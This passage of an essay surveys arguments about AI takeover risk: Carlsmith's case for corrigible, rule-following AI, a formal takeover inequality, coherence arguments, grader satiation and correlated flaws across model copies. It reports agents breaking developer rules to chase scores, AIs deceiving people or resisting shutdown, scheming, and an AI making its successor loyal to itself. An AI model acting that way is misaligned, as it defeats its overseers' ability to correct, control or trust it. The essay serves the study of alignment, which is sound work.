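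Thorstad adds that the term "misaligned" is far too broad. An AI that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To endanger humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or want something else so much that it outweighed that concern.

The rule-breaking agents that METR described two months later fit neither side's view well. Their apparent interest in how they would be scored was not at all alien, and anyone who has trained a system with scores could have guessed it. But in 2026, after years of work on making such systems follow instructions, a large number of agents acted on that interest at the same time in ways their developers had forbidden. Carlsmith had suggested that the reliability of current models, if it continued, would be enough for a great deal of useful and safe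 work, but he had made an exception for behaviour of this sort.

He also observed that AIs caught deceiving people or resisting shutdown had mostly done so for reasons humans can understand, such as finishing a task or protecting a value their developers had given them. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. He warned that this could change quickly, and that the published reasoning of some models already gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of a strange mind.

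### Safety without exactly right values

Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, accepts much of what Yudkowsky has argued since 2009. He agrees that if an AI has long-term goals that are not exactly right and optimises for them extremely hard, the resulting world will be roughly valueless to us. He also agrees that current methods won't get such goals exactly right. But he denies that anyone needs to build an AI like that.

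Carlsmith borrows a distinction from Yudkowsky. A *sovereign* AI has values so good that people could let it optimise all the galaxies without ever being able to stop it. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect values but accepts correction. Carlsmith wants developers to aim for something close to a corrigible AI, one that follows instructions without deceiving people, resisting shutdown or seizing power. He points out that a sovereign AI with perfect values would also take over the world, because it could do more good that way. An AI takes over because it wants some long-term outcome strongly enough, whether that outcome is good or bad.

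Wanting it is still not sufficient. Carlsmith describes an AI's decision in terms of its ambition, its satisfaction with what it can get by behaving, its aversion to failure, and its inhibitions about the methods it would have to use. Roughly, it will try to take over if

$$pW + (1-p)L - c > S$$

where $p$ is its chance of success, $W$ is how much it values success, $L$ is how much it values the result of a failed attempt, $c$ is its dislike of the methods, and $S$ is the value of continuing to obey. If $W$ is 100, $L$ is 0, $c$ is 20 and $S$ is 60, it needs a chance of success above 80 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect assume that $p$ is close to 1, and that the AI has so many routes to power that it can choose one it doesn't mind, which makes $c$ close to 0. Then it will take over whenever $W$ is even slightly greater than $S$. Carlsmith thinks this may be true of a full superintelligence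 but not of the somewhat weaker systems that he hopes will help with safety research.

Much of the safety in his plan comes from $c$. He wants the AI to judge actions as well as outcomes. Someone with a rule against lying refuses to tell this lie, even if refusing will lead them or others to tell five later. An AI that followed instructions in the same way would let people switch it off when they told it to, even though it could then never follow another instruction. It could still work towards a distant result, such as making money for someone over ten years, but it would do so because the instruction required it.

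The motives behind this behaviour need not be very human. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that training happened to produce. Both behave honestly in every test, and neither is pretending. Suppose the first AI is safe partly because it refuses to lie to gain power. The second will also refuse, as long as schmonesty rules out that lie too. The two concepts may differ in many strange cases that never arise, or that arise and do no harm. Two honest people, whom Carlsmith calls Bob and Sally, would also disagree about some bizarre hypothetical cases, and this wouldn't make either of them dishonest.

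He supports this with a contrast between classifying and maximising. Programs that recognise cats can fail on doctored pictures that would not fool a person, so they evidently don't see cats quite as we do, but they are still reliable enough for most purposes. Producing the most catlike image possible would be a much harder test of their concept of a cat, because maximising would favour images on which the program's concept differs from ours. A goal for the whole future has to pass this harder test, whereas an AI following a rule against seizing power only has to recognise such actions and reject them.

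If honesty and schmonesty disagree about one action in a million, an AI that makes a thousand ordinary decisions has about a 0.1 per cent chance of meeting a case where the difference matters. An AI that tried to be as schmonest as possible might just do something silly, such as adding forty pages of disclosures to every answer. Maximising almost anything about the distant future gives an AI a reason to take over the world, but maximising a property of its own actions doesn't automatically do so.

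Carlsmith says there are arguments for the fragility of value, but he has seen nothing similar for the *fragility of corrigibility*. This would be the claim that a small change to the standards a safe AI uses to make decisions would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power, even if the AI still behaved identically in every test.

### Pressure on the rules

The contrast between classifying and maximising is weaker when one AI does both. Suppose an AI is trying hard to make money and has a rule that blocks all but one in a million dangerous plans. If the AI thinks of ten dangerous plans, the rule will almost certainly block them all. If it thinks of a billion, about a thousand will get through, and the AI will choose one of those if it makes more money than any safe plan. Although the rule only classifies plans, the AI's search for the most profitable plan can therefore lead it to one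 that the rule wrongly allowed.

Researchers call this the problem of the *nearest unblocked neighbour*, and Carlsmith regards it as one of the two biggest difficulties for his approach. He agrees that an AI with very many routes to power could get around even a perfect copy of human moral rules by finding a route that broke none of them, so he also wants people to limit what an AI can do. He has a partial answer for an AI that pursues its task only because it wants to follow instructions. If its idea of following instructions goes wrong in a strange situation, its interest in the task may go wrong too, and it would become useless instead of dangerous.

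The other main difficulty Carlsmith raises is how much weight the AI should give the rules. An AI that gives only a little weight to not lying will lie when enough is at stake, but one that gives it unlimited weight may become too cautious to be useful, since almost any sentence has some chance of misleading. Carlsmith's best guess is that the weight has to be finite, so somebody will have to get it roughly right. The rules might also stop applying properly when the AI learns to think about the world in new terms, just as a definition in terms of Newton's physics might make no sense to someone who knew only quantum mechanics.

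He admits that two further problems become worse if an AI's motives are strange. The AI might be scheming, in which case its good behaviour in tests is no evidence about how it will behave later. And even an honest AI must at some point move from situations where it can't do serious harm to situations where it can, and people might not recover from its first serious failure. He suggests making AIs more capable only while they have no opportunity to go rogue, then testing them at their new level before giving them any. That would prevent their intelligence and opportunities from jumping at the same time, but testers still can't check how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to take over the world.

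Some readers doubted that the rules would go deep enough. One expected training to produce an AI that cares mainly about results, with a thin layer of rules on top. While working on a task, such an AI might treat a possible order to stop as one more obstacle. This reader would rather give the AI the goal of keeping its user in control, so that accepting correction was part of its goal. That would remove the conflict between goal and rule, but the AI would then be optimising for its user being "in control", and a slightly wrong version of that goal would face the harder kind of test.

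*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the same worry about human virtues such as honesty, which might not last long in a mind that also cares about outcomes. It adds that people may be honest and helpful partly because they live among others about as powerful as they are, and a superintelligence would have no such equals.

Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange minds more intelligent than humans to turn down power, and says that we "should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it". He hopes AIs of intermediate ability will help people find better methods before anyone builds a superintelligence.

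### Whether capable AIs have to be maximisers

If every capable AI eventually became a maximiser, AIs that followed rules would be only temporary. Yudkowsky has long defended a *coherence argument* for something close to that first claim. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. You could keep offering it the fruit it prefers to the one it has, charging a penny for each swap, until it had no money left. Agents that act as if they were maximising a single utility function can't lose money in this way, so on this argument powerful AIs should come to resemble them.

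Carlsmith replies that an agent with a rule against lying needn't have circular preferences. At any moment it can rank its options consistently, with honest ones at the top. Its preferences do change over time, because it most wants to avoid whichever lie it might tell now, but the theorems don't cover changes over time. Even if following rules did put the agent at a disadvantage, the disadvantage might be small. People who want to succeed usually gain more from energy and charisma than from making sure that nobody could trick them with a cycle of trades.

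Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, without relying on any theorem, that an AI with a huge mixture of preferences is likely to have at least one that is open-ended, and that it will then always have a use for more resources. The first step holds if the preferences are numerous and independent. With 100 of them, each with a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is over 99 per cent. But this shows only that the AI would have some reason to take over. As Carlsmith points out, its other preferences might outweigh that reason, and some AIs might have only one or two strange preferences.

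Thorstad makes a similar point about people. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. So an AI with many goals would not necessarily sacrifice most of them for power. But this is reassuring only if a takeover would damage at least one of its other goals.

Some unintended motives might be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mainly wants a grader to give its work a high score. Developers could give it that score, as long as they hadn't caught it doing anything dangerous and doing so didn't make it less useful. They would then raise $S$ in the inequality above while giving up almost nothing. The proposal suits an AI that wants one high score, but it would work much less well for one that wanted to be certain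 of high scores for ever, since that AI would have a reason to guard its grader against everyone.

Belrose and Pope doubt that an internal search for high scores would lead to a takeover. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that, with more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. Patients would still not get their operations. The example fairly represents a system that only chooses among a language model's suggestions, but it is less informative about an agent that acts in the world and learns from what happens.

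Developers may build maximisers deliberately, because customers want AIs that can work towards a goal for months. Carlsmith takes this possibility more seriously than the possibility that developers build them by accident. But he notes that a task lasting a few years is very different from a goal for all the galaxies, and he sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI with a goal that large. Customers also want AIs that obey the rest of their instructions.

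### Time to correct mistakes

Even a maximiser with slightly wrong values does limited damage while people can still change it. Grace thought this meant that fragility depended partly on speed, since people would be trying to correct AI systems while those systems gained influence. Suppose AIs make 1 per cent of the world's important decisions and their share doubles every year. They will be making all of them in under seven years. If people can find and fix half of the remaining error every three months, they will have time for 26 rounds, which would leave less than a ten-millionth of the original error. If the share doubles every week, the AIs will be making all the decisions before people finish the first round.

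Real corrections are less dependable because some errors stay hidden. If an AI deliberately hides its errors, corrections will not remove half of them every quarter.

Grace also pointed out that the world already contains many powerful things that don't share broad human values, including companies and political processes. Law and social pressure keep them more or less in check, though she found even this situation fairly alarming. It wasn't obvious to her that imperfect AIs would be worse, or that the errors remaining once AIs controlled most decisions would prevent a future we would recognise as wonderful.

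### Several AIs with different flaws

Carlsmith expects that if some copies of an AI go rogue in unusual situations, people can use the others to deal with them. How much this helps depends on whether the copies fail independently. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of going rogue. If the failures are independent, about 10 copies will go rogue and 990 will be available to stop them. If all the copies would share any hidden flaw, there is a 99 per cent chance that none go rogue and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of rogue copies is the same in both cases, but only the second could be a catastrophe.

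Copies of one model have the same motives, so if one cares about schmonesty, they all do. But they might not all meet the situation that exposes the flaw at the same time, which gives people some protection. Models from different companies should have more varied flaws, although they learn from much of the same text and often give very similar answers. Using AIs to train their successors would remove some of that protection, because a flawed model could pass on its own goals. One of Carlsmith's readers asked what would stop an AI from making the next model loyal to that AI and then letting the company sell the new model.

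The variety that protects people from a shared flaw also makes it harder to ensure that every developer is careful. Another reader objected that one company's success in building obedient AIs would not stop another from building a maximiser. Carlsmith had heard a version of this concern, that unless someone enforces limits on AI development, the world will always be at risk from the next person who wants to build an AI dictator. He thinks nobody has adequately defended its assumption that attackers would have a lasting advantage over defenders. If attackers did have that advantage, he would want people to ask their obedient superintelligences how to deal with it, and he accepts that the answer might be to restrict who can build such systems.
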